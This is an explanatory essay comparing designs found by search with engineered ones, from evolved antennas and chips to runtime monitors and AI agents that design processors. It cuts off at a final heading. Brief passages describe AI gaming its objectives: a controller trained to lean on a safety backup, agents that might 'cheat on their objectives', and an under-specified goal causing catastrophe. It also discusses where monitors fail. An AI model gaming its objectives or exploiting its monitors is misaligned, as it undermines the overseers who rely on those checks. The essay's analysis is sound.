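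The searches for a mode sorter and a mirror each took about 200 steps. To keep the shapes manufacturable, the team set a minimum feature size of 80 to 100 nanometres, limited how sharply edges could curve, and filtered out awkward details at every step. It then checked each result in a full three-dimensional simulation and removed by hand any small features that were likely to be made incorrectly. The finished devices look like irregular patterns of holes and ridges. Toby Bi describes such a structure as "often one no human would have drawn" in Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition*.

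Bi and colleagues estimate that their splitters take up between a fiftieth and a three-hundredth of the area of representative conventional ones, and their mode sorters about a five-hundredth. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) says all three devices are smaller by a factor of 500, which is more than the paper claims for the splitters. Live Science's *Beyond human intuition* calls the method AI, but the method is numerical optimisation and doesn't learn from examples.

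Their optical performance is less striking. The smallest splitter, 5 micrometres square, loses about 1.9 decibels, or a third of the light. Its crosstalk, the light that ends up in the wrong channel, was −8 decibels for both colours in simulation, but −7 for one colour and −3 for the other in the finished device. Lower is better, and −3 means a ratio of about one half. The team blames the increase on imperfect side walls and gaps that did not fill completely. A splitter 8 micrometres square did better, with measured crosstalk of −11 decibels and a loss of 1.5 decibels. The best mirror reflected 98.5 per cent of the light.

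Search found devices much smaller than conventional ones, but some of them lose a good deal of light. Ten devices in a row that each lost 2 decibels would pass only 1 per cent of the light. According to Live Science, the team has not yet combined the components into a complete circuit.

### Radio chips with a learned simulator

Chips for high-frequency radio contain small metal structures that split, combine and filter signals. At tens of billions of cycles per second, a slight change in the shape of the metal can greatly change its effect on the signal. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, engineers typically choose a standard arrangement of elements, then adjust it using slow parameter sweeps, ad hoc optimisation or experience.

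In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, the Princeton group of Karahan, Shao and Sengupta drops the standard arrangement and divides a surface into small patches that can form almost any shape. If each patch is either metal or bare, a grid of only 16 by 16 allows 2²⁵⁶ layouts, or about 10⁷⁷. A full electromagnetic simulation of every candidate would make the search far too slow.

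The group therefore trains a neural network to imitate the simulator. According to MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, the network receives a layout and the positions of its connections, then predicts how much of a signal entering at each connection will come out at the others and how the structure will radiate. An evolutionary algorithm can then score large numbers of layouts by how closely their predicted behaviour matches what the engineers asked for. *Deep learning enabled generalized inverse design* (2024), the group's paper in *Nature Communications*, reports that the method produces designs in minutes, including designs for complete broadband circuits.

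The newsletter article *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* reports that the group had a handful of the designs made and that they worked. Many of the layouts look like QR codes. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta told The Engineer in *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The group later added reinforcement learning and diffusion models, which generate a layout by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports that the resulting circuits matched and sometimes outperformed designs by experienced engineers, but it gives no figures for how often they outperformed them or by how much.

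Other researchers use similar methods. In *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026), a diffusion model takes the desired behaviour and proposes layouts within seconds. A separate network predicts each layout's behaviour and ranks the layouts by error.

A learned simulator adds a risk that the antenna team did not have. Because the network is an approximation, a search through thousands of layouts will tend to favour those whose performance the network overestimates. Engineers can catch such mistakes by fully simulating the best candidates before they pay for a chip, and by measuring the chip afterwards.

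People still make many of the decisions. Electronics For You explains that engineers choose the circuit's architecture and electrical connections, and the program works out the physical layout. The group also offers a mode that produces more conventional shapes, which are easier to analyse and debug but may perform less well.

Flint objected that people should not trust complex machines they cannot explain, and Sengupta's remark suggests that people cannot explain some of these layouts. But a design found by search can be easy to understand, as the pedal arm was. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, give the example of packing goods on a pallet. Engineers may need an evolutionary algorithm to find a good arrangement, but anyone can see that the boxes fit. The article also shows an evolved bridge with no recognisable arches, pillars or cables, and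 Ronald and Sipper doubt that readers would want to walk across it. They call the fear irrational but think products of this kind need extremely rigorous testing.

Physicists know the equations that govern the antenna, the photonic devices and the radio structures, computers can solve those equations accurately, and engineers can judge a design by a few numbers. Linden and colleagues expect evolutionary design to be useful wherever engineers have simulators that are fast, accurate and capable enough. Nobody has a simulator that covers everything that matters in a whole car, or a complete list of what to score.

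### Environments as selectors

Chvykov suggests that an engineer who can't list every requirement could instead build an environment in which only designs that behave as required can last. Anyone who writes an objective by hand is likely to forget something, and he notes that researchers who study the risks of AI worry about this. In his example, a system asked to design a better toaster might kill everyone in the process because nobody told it not to. Natural selection needs no list of requirements, since animals that live in a cold place have to cope with cold whether or not anyone has worked out what that involves.

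He and his colleagues tested a version of the idea with a swarm of simple robots and published the results in *Science* in 2021. Each robot was a flat body with an arm hinged at either end, like a large staple. It could flap its arms but not travel by itself. The researchers programmed the arms to repeat a fixed cycle of movements and put three robots inside a ring, where the robots moved by pushing against one another.

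The robots jostled about, then fell into regular collective patterns that resembled a dance. Nobody had programmed the dances. The explanation that the researchers proposed is that some arrangements respond to the flapping with violent, irregular motion, which soon breaks them up. Others respond smoothly and so tend to last. The researchers called the irregular part of the motion "rattling" and measured it for an arrangement q as

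R(q) = ½ ln det C(q)

where C(q) describes how widely the robots' velocities vary when they are in that arrangement. They predicted that the share of time the swarm spends in an arrangement would be roughly

p(q) ∝ e^(−γR(q))

with γ a constant close to 1. If γ is exactly 1 and one arrangement has a rattling value 3 lower than another, the swarm should spend about 20 times as long in it.

The experiments broadly agreed. When the researchers changed the cycle of arm movements, different dances appeared, and when they made the movements more random, the order faded. Chvykov describes the patterns as extremely robust, whereas conventionally programmed swarms often fail if one robot is slightly off. He also points to India's living-root bridges, which people make by training tree roots along a scaffold. The scaffold determines the shape of the bridge, but nobody plans where each root will thicken.

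The swarm shows that an environment can favour some kinds of order without anyone describing them in advance. This falls well short of showing that an environment can select a good machine. Only the robots' arrangement changed, and the arrangements that lasted were the stable ones, which need not be useful. To get a useful arrangement, the researchers would have to find arm movements for which it is also the one with little rattling. This may be much harder for a machine with thousands of parts than for three robots in a ring.

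A larger difficulty is that an environment can select only against hazards it contains. If engineers bred brake hoses for years on cars in Dubai, they would learn nothing about cracking at −46 °C. Somebody has to think of including the cold, as the people who wrote the hose standard did. Ronald and Sipper describe an imaginary face scanner that recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at city hall, because the lighting there is different. The engineer in their example works out that the light is to blame but can't explain the failure from the network's internal numbers, and can only retrain the scanner on site.

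A real environment still has an advantage over a written list of test conditions. A winter in Norway exposes a car to salt, ice, vibration and darkness in combinations that nobody would think to write down, and engineers do not need to know how each combination causes damage.

Rare hazards are a problem even in a real environment. Suppose a dangerous combination arises once in 100,000 trials, and the search runs 4,000 trials, as the one for the pedal arm did. The probability that the combination occurs even once is

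1 − (1 − 0.00001)^4000 ≈ 0.04

If a rare hazard occurs, it affects a single candidate, and other designs with the same weakness may survive because they didn't encounter it. Engineers can deliberately make a hazard more common, but only if they have already thought of it, so they still need a list of hazards.

The environment must also penalise harm to other people. Hitting a pedestrian may only dent a car's bonnet, so a search that kept whichever cars lasted longest on real roads would do little to favour cars that avoid pedestrians. The designers would have to remember to count pedestrians' injuries against the car.

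## The case for overlapping parts, as in organisms

The performance of the evolved antenna and the photonic chips is evidence in favor of designing by search. Some engineers also admire evolved systems because organisms keep working after some of their parts fail. Most people with one kidney live normally, and someone with an injured finger can pick up a cup with the other fingers. In contrast, a driver whose brake pedal linkage snaps has no foot brake. These engineers want machines to have different parts that can do some of one another's work.

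### Voting among unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could be more reliable than its parts, with vacuum tubes and nerve cells in mind. He gave this work as lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

Suppose three identical machines receive the same input, and each gives a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability p. A voting device passes on the answer that at least two of them give. The vote goes wrong if all three machines are wrong, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of exactly two errors is 3p²(1 − p). The total is

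3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.01, the vote is wrong with probability 0.000298, about 34 times less often than one machine alone. If p is 0.5, the vote gains nothing, and above 0.5 it makes errors more common.

Von Neumann's formula requires the three machines to fail independently, as the two brake circuits in the fault tree had to. Three machines of the same design may all give the same wrong answer because they share a flaw or overheat in the same cabinet.

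The voting device can fail as well. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the chance of a wrong answer becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

If three copies of a part each err with probability p = 0.01, and the voter that takes their majority errs with probability ε = 0.001, the result is wrong with probability of about 0.0013, mostly because of the voter. In a long calculation, the result of one vote is an input to the next. Von Neumann showed that errors stay under control only if ε is below one sixth. With ε at 0.08, the error rate settles at about 10 per cent. At one sixth or above, the answers become close to random, however accurate the first inputs were.

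Engineers adopted the simplest version under the name triple-modular redundancy. Lyons explained in 1962 that the three modules can be complete computers or much smaller units, such as circuits that add two numbers. But protecting every step of a calculation in the way von Neumann first considered would require tripling the equipment again for each step. A 160-step calculation would need about 3¹⁶⁰ components, which von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

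He therefore proposed a method that needs fewer parts, called multiplexing. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same message. The bundle counts as yes if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and as no if at most 7 per cent are on. Anything in between is a malfunction. Since every operation adds errors, a restoring stage follows it. In one version, this stage shuffles the wires, takes them in threes and passes on the majority in each group. By the same formula for the vote, if 20 per cent of the wires are wrong, one pass through perfect voters leaves about 10 per cent wrong, a second leaves 3 per cent and a third 0.3 per cent.

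Von Neumann worked out the size of the bundles for a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds and going wrong once in 200 operations. Limiting the computer to one error in eight hours would take about 14,000 wires in each bundle. Making the bundles 25 per cent larger would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He considered this impractical with the components of his day, but not necessarily unreasonable for something as small as a nerve cell.

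He also called it unrealistic to assume, as his calculation does, that every component has the same fixed chance of error. A real component's chance of error depends on its inputs, age and surroundings. He doubted that the nervous system follows such a rigid plan, because it seemed to him more flexible and less uniform than bundles of identical wires.

### Different parts that overlap

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally describe degeneracy, in which structurally different parts overlap in function. They find it at every level of life, from the genetic code to whole populations, and argue that natural selection both requires it and inevitably produces it.

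The body's energy supply is an example of overlap. People can live on carbohydrates, fats or proteins, and the body digests and extracts energy from each by different chemical steps. After about a day without food, the liver's store of carbohydrate runs low and the body relies more on fat. The overlap is only partial. Red blood cells can burn only glucose, so the liver has to keep making some, partly from protein.

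The kidneys are closer to von Neumann's identical machines. Either kidney can do the job alone, but diabetes can damage both because they have the same weaknesses. By contrast, a fault in the chemistry of burning fat leaves the chemistry of burning sugar largely intact.

Degeneracy also makes it easier for a species to change. Gerald Jay Sussman's *Building Robust Systems* (2007) describes how, when a cell accidentally copies a gene, one copy can keep doing the original work while the other accumulates mutations. Occasionally the altered copy turns out to be useful. Similarly, if a change in the environment makes one way of getting food useless, an animal with other ways survives, and natural selection can alter the unused one without killing the animal.

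Kirschner and Gerhart (1998), in *Evolvability*, list redundancy among several properties that help animals evolve. Another is weak linkage, in which signals between cells mostly switch existing behaviour on or off, so one tissue can change without new instructions for its neighbours. They also list exploratory processes, in which the body produces many possibilities and keeps those that work. For example, cells short of oxygen release hormones that make blood vessels grow towards them, so the genome doesn't need to specify where every capillary goes.

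### Sussman's proposal for engineers

Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT, wants engineers to build degeneracy into their systems. He complains that a small change in what people want from a program often requires a large change to the program, because programmers fit each piece tightly to one job. Engineers duplicate parts when a failure would be very serious, but they almost never give a system several different ways of doing the same thing. They usually consider several plans for each component, then build one and discard the rest.

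He would have several people independently write procedures for the same class of problem and keep them all in the finished system. The system would run every procedure, compare the results and choose the best, or take a vote if it had no other way to judge them. It would also record every case in which a procedure failed, so that the people who wrote that procedure could improve it.

Procedures that work in completely different ways can check each other before they finish. In Sussman's example, the designers know that the product of two quantities in one procedure must equal the sum of two quantities in the other. The computer can test this as soon as it has all four numbers. A mismatch reveals an error, even though neither procedure repeats the other's calculation.

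Building a system with overlapping parts costs more than building a single tightly fitted design. Sussman thinks brittle systems probably cost far more, through disasters and the time people spend rebuilding them, but he gives no figures. The part of the system that chooses between procedures also needs careful design, as NASA found with the two-version control system that Leveson described.

Sussman admits that engineers who want a system to cope with situations they never considered can't be sure it will behave correctly in them. Special mechanisms are usually easier to prove things about than general ones, so requiring proof pushes programmers towards narrow parts. He gives the example of arithmetic that users can extend to new kinds of mathematical object. A program written for ordinary numbers may then work on matrices without changes. But if its author assumed that a × b equals b ×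 a, which is false for matrices, it will give wrong answers.

Sussman still wants proofs for critical components, but he objects to requiring one before a method may be used in a new situation. He argues that an autopilot should make a good-faith attempt to fly an aircraft with damage its designer did not anticipate. Flint would not trust a sorting network with people's lives beyond the limits of its tests, but there may be no tested alternative for Sussman's damaged aircraft. The two positions are compatible if the autopilot uses proven methods while they apply and tries others only when the proven ones have stopped working. Sussman himself speaks of using methods outside their proven range "on a tight leash".

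### A simulated fleet of vehicles

In *Evolutionary Mechanics* (2011), Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues tested the idea on a planning problem for military vehicles. One of the team worked for Australia's defence research organisation, and the rest were at the University of Birmingham.

Every vehicle in their simulation can do exactly two types of task and has ten units of time to divide between them. Two vehicles are redundant if they do the same two tasks, and degenerate if they have exactly one task in common. The fleet faces ten scenarios, each with a different list of demands. For one scenario its score is

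f = Σ_j max(0, e_j − d_j)²

where e_j is the time that task j needs and d_j is the time the fleet gives it. The researchers average f over the ten scenarios and call a fleet more robust the lower the average is. A score of zero means that the fleet met every demand.

An invented example with four tasks, A to D, and four vehicles shows how overlap can help or hurt. In the redundant fleet, two vehicles do A and B, and the other two do C and D. In the degenerate fleet, each vehicle does a different pair of tasks: AB, BC, CD or DA.

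| Time needed for A, B, C, D | Redundant fleet | Degenerate fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | Meets all demands | Meets all demands |
| 15, 10, 5, 10 | 5 units short, score 13 | Meets all demands |
| 20, 0, 0, 20 | Meets all demands | 10 units short, score 50 |

When A needs five more units and C five fewer, the redundant fleet's spare time is in vehicles that can't do A. In the degenerate fleet, the vehicle that does B and C can take on more of B, which frees the first vehicle for A. In the last row, demand has shifted from B to A and from C to D, which matches the redundant fleet's pairings exactly. The redundant fleet meets all of this demand, while the degenerate fleet leaves a BC vehicle idle.

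Whitacre and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design larger redundant and degenerate fleets, with the same number of vehicles and the same number of possible designs. At first, demand shifted only within fixed pairs of tasks. Redundant fleets could reach a perfect score, while degenerate fleets came close but did not always reach it. The researchers then tested the finished fleets on new scenarios. When demand still shifted within the same pairs, redundant fleets often remained perfect but sometimes did very badly, while degenerate fleets lost performance more gradually. When demand could shift between any two tasks, both kinds did worse, but degenerate fleets did substantially better than redundant ones.

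They also designed fleets for unrestricted shifts from the start. Degenerate fleets improved faster and ended up more robust. After 3,000 rounds the researchers replaced all the scenarios, and the degenerate fleets adapted to the new scenarios faster than they had adapted to the old ones. Fleets gained much of the benefit even when only 20 per cent of their vehicles could depart from the redundant pattern.

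Overlap is useful only if somebody can reassign the vehicles. When the researchers fixed in advance how every vehicle would divide its time, degenerate and redundant fleets did equally badly. Degenerate fleets could also take much longer to reach a stable assignment, although most of the improvement came early. The simulation left out the cost of developing new types of vehicle and the savings from buying many of the same type, both of which favour redundancy.

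The comparison also put the redundant fleets at a disadvantage, because the algorithm could change how many vehicles of each type they had but not which tasks were paired, even after demand had stopped following those pairs. A human planner might order vehicles with better pairings. The disturbances were all changes in demand, and no vehicle broke down, so the study is more direct evidence for Sussman's claim that overlap helps a system adapt than for the claim that overlap protects a system from failing parts.

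Whitacre and colleagues suspect that no kind of fleet would cope if conditions changed too far or too fast. They recommend degeneracy where many people or machines can make their own decisions towards a common aim. They consider using it difficult and possibly unwise where an organisation needs central control and a clear view of the whole system. People who certify braking systems usually need that clear view.

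### Steering living material

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, would have engineers rely more on what the material can do by itself. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) and other essays, he argues that groups of cells have goals, meaning states that they reach by different routes after a disturbance, somewhat as a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature. Engineers who could change these goals would not need to specify what each cell does.

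Some of Levin's evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a missing head or tail. When researchers cut the worms and briefly blocked the electrical connections between their cells, some grew a head at both ends. Those worms grew two heads again when they were later cut in plain water, although nobody had altered their genes. He and his colleagues have also shown that tadpoles with misplaced eyes and jaws often become largely normal frogs, because the organs move by unusual routes to roughly the right places.

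Levin and the roboticist Josh Bongard then worked with others to make small moving objects, which they called xenobots, from the cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Bongard described the first xenobots in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020). An evolutionary algorithm arranged blocks of simulated skin and heart muscle and scored how well each arrangement did a task, such as travelling as far as possible. The team then built some of the best designs by hand from living tissue. The beating muscle pushed the xenobots along the bottom of a dish, and they lasted a week or more on the food stored in their cells.

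In 2021 the group left out most of the sculpting. Skin tissue from frog embryos formed balls without help, and the balls grew tiny beating hairs and swam. They healed after the researchers cut them, although no engineer had specified how they should close a wound.

The healing supports Levin's claim that cells can do useful work without instructions for each step. The xenobots are weaker evidence that engineers can steer cells by setting goals. In the first experiments, the goal of travelling far was only in the computer's score, and people achieved it by cutting and placing tissue. In the later ones, the researchers mostly chose the tissue and observed what it did. Levin eventually wants to build an "anatomical compiler" that would turn a description of a desired body into signals that make cells build it. The two-headed worms show that such signals can exist, but researchers found that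 signal by experiment and couldn't have calculated it from a drawing.

Later in 2021 the group reported that xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells pushed the cells into piles, some of which developed into new xenobots. The process stopped after a few generations. Each new xenobot was made of cells the researchers had supplied, so it inherited no genetic changes from the xenobots that had piled them up.

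### Drexler's contrast

If a self-copying machine passed on changes, its ability to tolerate them could become dangerous. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, explained why in a 1989 paper, *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems*. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces his summary.

Drexler argues that to evolve, a system must regularly tolerate small, uncoordinated structural changes and sometimes benefit from them. It must keep working and competing after each change. Organisms can do this because their tissues adjust to whatever is next to them. If a mutation makes a leg slightly longer, muscle, skin and blood vessels grow to fit. Conventional machines generally lack this tolerance, so if one gear is slightly too large, the gearbox jams unless someone also changes the other gears and the casing. Human designers can make all those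 changes together on paper, and an intermediate design may be useful to them as an idea even if it would never run.

The difference is large when changes arise by chance. Suppose each of three changes occurs once in a million copies, and a population makes a billion copies each generation. If the system works after any one of the changes, each will appear about a thousand times per generation, and selection can build them up one after another. If it works only with all three, they must occur in the same copy, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ per copy and would happen about once in a billion generations. Simon's thief had the same advantage over someone who had to get all ten dials right at once.

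A conventional machine that could copy itself would therefore mostly produce either accurate copies or broken ones. The reference work *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* treats this as a safety feature and argues that designers should want small changes to make such a machine fail reliably. It quotes Yudkowsky's remark that evolved organisms are very good at evolving because they have evolved, whereas deliberate designs contain precise patterns that break easily. The work also groups replicators that engineers design with evolutionary algorithms with natural ones, since both come from a long series of small steps.

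Together, these arguments are a serious objection to imitating organisms. The overlapping, self-adjusting parts that keep a system running when something breaks also keep it running when something mutates. Selection then favours whichever versions make the most copies of themselves, and those may do less and less of what their makers wanted.

Readers of Futurismic doubted that the contrast was so sharp. One had found that some programs largely keep working after random pieces of their code are deleted, and that a computer can run with a damaged disk. Another suspected a double standard, because people say an organism works if it survives and reproduces, but a machine works only if it does its job perfectly. This is a fair point about everyday machines, but Drexler's argument concerns survival and copying, so the lower standard is the relevant one for self-copying machines.

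The Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution* replies instead that evolution acts on the genome, so a design's ability to evolve depends on whether small changes to its instructions lead to other workable designs. A body of rigid, closely fitting parts could still evolve if one change to its instructions resized all the parts together. Designers who rely on brittleness for safety would therefore have to check the instructions as well as the parts.

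The objection applies fully to engineered bacteria, which copy themselves, mutate and tolerate a lot of damage, but not to a car with two kinds of brake, because cars don't reproduce.

### How often contained bacteria escape

Biologists have tried to make such bacteria safe by removing the overlap at one chosen point. An older method disables a gene so that the bacterium needs a nutrient that people must supply. But the bacterium may find that nutrient in soil or get it from other microbes. In 2015 two groups made *Escherichia coli* depend instead on synthetic amino acids, which are protein building blocks not found in nature. Both started from a strain that members of the two groups had earlier created together by altering its genetic code to free one three-letter "word", which could then stand for the new amino acid.

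In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design* (2015), Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues redesigned essential enzymes to hold their shape only when they contain a synthetic amino acid. The best strains needed it in more than one enzyme. Over two weeks, the researchers found no escapes, or cells that could grow without the amino acid, among about a trillion cells. In *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids* (2015), Rovner and colleagues put the codon for a synthetic amino acid into several essential genes. Their best strain needed the amino acid for three of those genes and produced no detectable escapes when they grew about 100 billion cells for 7 days on plates or 20 days in liquid. Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health recommend an escape rate below one in 100 million cells.

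These strains use Drexler's arithmetic. A cell that needs the amino acid in three places gains nothing from a mutation that repairs only one of them. The rest of the cell remains as tolerant as before. A single mutation that affected all three places would defeat the arrangement, for instance by making the cell read the free word as an ordinary amino acid, so Rovner and colleagues also deleted some of the genes that could most easily mutate in that way.

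Finding no escapes among a trillion cells is compatible with a true escape rate of up to about three in a trillion. At that rate, a large industrial tank, which can hold a thousand trillion bacteria, would contain about 3,000 that could grow without the amino acid.

In a longer test, reported in *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution and in coculture with mammalian cells* (2021), Kunjapur and colleagues grew three populations of the bacteria for 100 days while steadily reducing the supply of the amino acid, and saw no escapes. But the bacteria evolved, and by the end they grew normally on a tenth of the concentration their ancestors had needed. Containment that relied on a low concentration of the amino acid, rather than none, to prevent growth would therefore have been weaker after 100 days than at the start.

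## The case for search within specified boundaries

The biologists who made bacteria depend on a synthetic amino acid controlled one thing the cells need and left most of the rest as it had evolved. Some engineers would treat designs found by search similarly. They would specify what a part may do to the rest of the machine, check those limits separately, and let search determine the part's internal design. NASA's evolved antenna fits this description.

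The antenna is an easy case because a few measurements describe nearly everything it does. A learned controller that drives a car keeps encountering new situations, and nobody can measure its response to all of them beforehand. Processors also have too many possible inputs to test them all. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers, so testing addition on every pair at a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years.

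Engineers can enforce a controller's limits while the machine is running. For a processor, they can instead have a learned system write a design made of specified parts, then check the parts before anyone builds the chip.

### A monitor and a backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that nobody has verified with a simple monitor and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. Several times a second, the following happens:

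1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor predicts the state of the machine a moment later if it carries out the command.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that predicted state, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise a switch gives control to the backup.

In the notation of *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the command that reaches the machine in state x is

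u_act(x) = u_des(x) if φ₁(x) ∈ C_S, and u_b(x) otherwise

where u_des is the complex controller's command, φ₁(x) is the predicted next state, C_S is the set of safe states, and u_b is the backup's command.

As an invented example, take a delivery van with a learned controller, a speed limit of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a stationary obstacle ahead. The backup only brakes. It takes 0.3 seconds to act, during which the van holds its speed, and then it slows the van by 6 metres per second every second. The engineers want the van to stop at least 2 metres short of any obstacle. If v is the speed and d the distance to the obstacle, a state is safe when

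v ≤ 20 and d ≥ 0.3v + v²/12 + 2

Suppose the van is doing 15 metres per second, 28 metres from the obstacle, and the controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later the van would be doing 15.2 metres per second with 26.49 metres left. The formula requires 25.81 metres at that speed, so the monitor allows the command. If the controller then repeats the command, the predicted speed is 15.4 metres per second with 24.96 metres left, but the formula requires 26.38. The backup therefore takes over and stops the van about 2.7 metres from the obstacle. The monitor enforces the speed limit in the same way. At 19.9 metres per second, the same command would take the van to 20.1, so the monitor would block it.

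The argument that this is safe has two steps. First, the van starts in a state from which the backup can stop it in time. Second, the monitor lets a command through only if the backup could also stop the van in time from the next state, so the backup always takes over from a safe state. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller works. If the engineers replaced it with a random number generator, the van would be much worse at delivering parcels, but the backup could still stop it in time.

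The backup can keep the machine moving, as an aircraft in flight requires. Auto GCAS, the automatic system that keeps some military jets from hitting the ground, rolls the aircraft and pulls it up in a predefined manoeuvre. Other designs repeatedly calculate the backup's path as the machine moves, rather than relying on a backup that engineers have verified in advance. They can always revert to the latest path that the calculation showed to be safe.

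Safety of this kind can reduce performance. If the engineers assume that wet brakes will slow the van at only 3 metres per second squared, the backup must allow 44 metres, instead of about 25 metres, for stopping from 15 metres per second. It would then interrupt the learned controller much more often, and the van would lose some of that controller's benefit.

### What the monitor misses

The guarantee holds only if the monitor's inputs and assumptions are right. If the sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 10 metres, the van hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h, even though the monitor calculates correctly and the backup applies the brakes as specified. If the sensor is accurate but ice reduces the van's deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the van hits it at about 43 km/h. A pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead is a different problem, because every earlier command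 was safe when the monitor checked it.

The distance often comes from a neural network that recognises objects in camera images. The verified monitor then depends on another design found by search. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will allow the van to accelerate towards them.

A monitor also enforces only the limits that someone has written down. The van could drive round the depot until its battery was flat without exceeding either limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that most existing monitors concentrate on local dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. It proposes checking whether each high-level command still leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

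The backup may be dangerous in some circumstances. Hard braking is a poor response on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The computer at the chemical reactor Leveson describes also had a very simple response to faults, and that response caused the accident.

The controller may also learn to drive fast towards obstacles and leave the braking to the backup if engineers train it with the monitor running and don't penalise interventions. The van would then rely every day on a system intended for emergencies, and any error in the monitor's assumptions would matter far more often.

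### Learned systems that write specified parts

Flint observed in 2020 that engineers had automated search but not design. Large language models have since made it possible to combine the two. A model is the product of search, and nobody specified what its internal numbers are for, but it can write a design divided into named parts with stated functions. Engineers can then check the design without understanding the model.

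An earlier project automated processor design without that kind of document. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a processor that a program generated in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The processor could run Linux, and it performed about as well on the Dhrystone speed test as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from 1991. People designing an equivalent processor by hand took about 5,000 working hours.

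Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an AI agent from their chip-design startup, Verkor, designed a processor from 219 words of requirements. The agent is a program that lets language models use engineering software through a long series of steps. The requirements included the RISC-V instruction set, an open standard for the basic operations a processor can perform. They also included five stages, so that the processor could work on up to five instructions at once, and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction.

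The agent first wrote a proposal stating what each stage had to do and what signals would pass between stages. After reviewing the proposal, it wrote the modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and tested each one separately. It then ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with Spike's, the standard reference simulator for RISC-V. Once the results matched, it used layout software to produce the file a chip factory would need, and changed the circuit wherever signals arrived too late.

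The comparison helped the agent find a bug in which the third value that the processor stored went to register 5 instead of register 2. The agent traced the error to a jump, an instruction to continue from somewhere else in the program. The processor fetches the instructions after a jump before it has finished the jump, so it must then discard them. The agent's written design required this, but the circuit carried out one of the unwanted instructions. Flint wanted a process that produces a machine along with its manual. Verkor's agent comes close, but its manual, the written design, described the circuit incorrectly until a test exposed the difference.

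The finished design runs at 1.48 billion cycles per second, short of the 1.6 billion requested. Verkor compares its performance with that of an entry-level Intel chip from 2011. The whole process took 12 hours.

The 219 words were only a small part of the specification. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, and Spike could supply the correct result for any test program. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor's follow-up, acknowledges another objection, that published RISC-V designs may have been in the models' training data. In it, a newer version of the agent spent about 80 hours designing a less familiar kind of chip, which speeds up a method of compressing a language model's working memory.

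Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured the first processor and that Verkor had tested it only in simulation. The layout used a university's model of a modern manufacturing process. The company planned to demonstrate the design in July 2026 on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another circuit.

### When AI also writes the specification

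Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, had its AI agents choose the architecture as well. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes the resulting processor, Frostbite, which has its own instruction set. People first chose the programs it should run well. The agents then read research papers, built models in Python and settled on a design that breaks a program into many small operations that can run in any order.

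The project's first description, a 141-page English document, contained physically impossible numbers, and the company eventually deleted it. The project used the company's own language, ASL, for the precise specification. Software can translate ASL into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. The company claims that this prevents a large class of bugs and makes it harder for agents to cheat on their objectives. Even if Lean can check a specification, that doesn't prove that the whole finished circuit meets it.

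The agents tested ideas on a model of the chip that ran about 200 times faster than a circuit simulation. At first the model's power estimates were wrong by almost 250 per cent in some cases, but an automated process adjusted the model until its estimates were within 5 per cent of the circuit simulation. Groups of agents then proposed changes, checked them against the specification and measured their effects. They tried 58 ideas and kept 37.

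Architect Labs claims that Frostbite, which exists only in simulation, does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a similar-sized conventional processor, averaged over 25 programs. It hasn't named the other processor, citing legal reasons. The ratio averaged 6.02 on the ten programs that the agents used for tuning and 3.83 on the other 15, including one where it was only 1.15. One would expect this gap from a search that kept changes because they improved particular scores, although the two groups of programs may also differ in other ways.

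The company's earlier chip, Redwood, is intended for robots and drones. Two human architects wrote its specification, and the company says its AI did the rest of the circuit design and verification in under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA. Its claimed efficiency advantage over an Nvidia product is based on the projected performance of a manufactured version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

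### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

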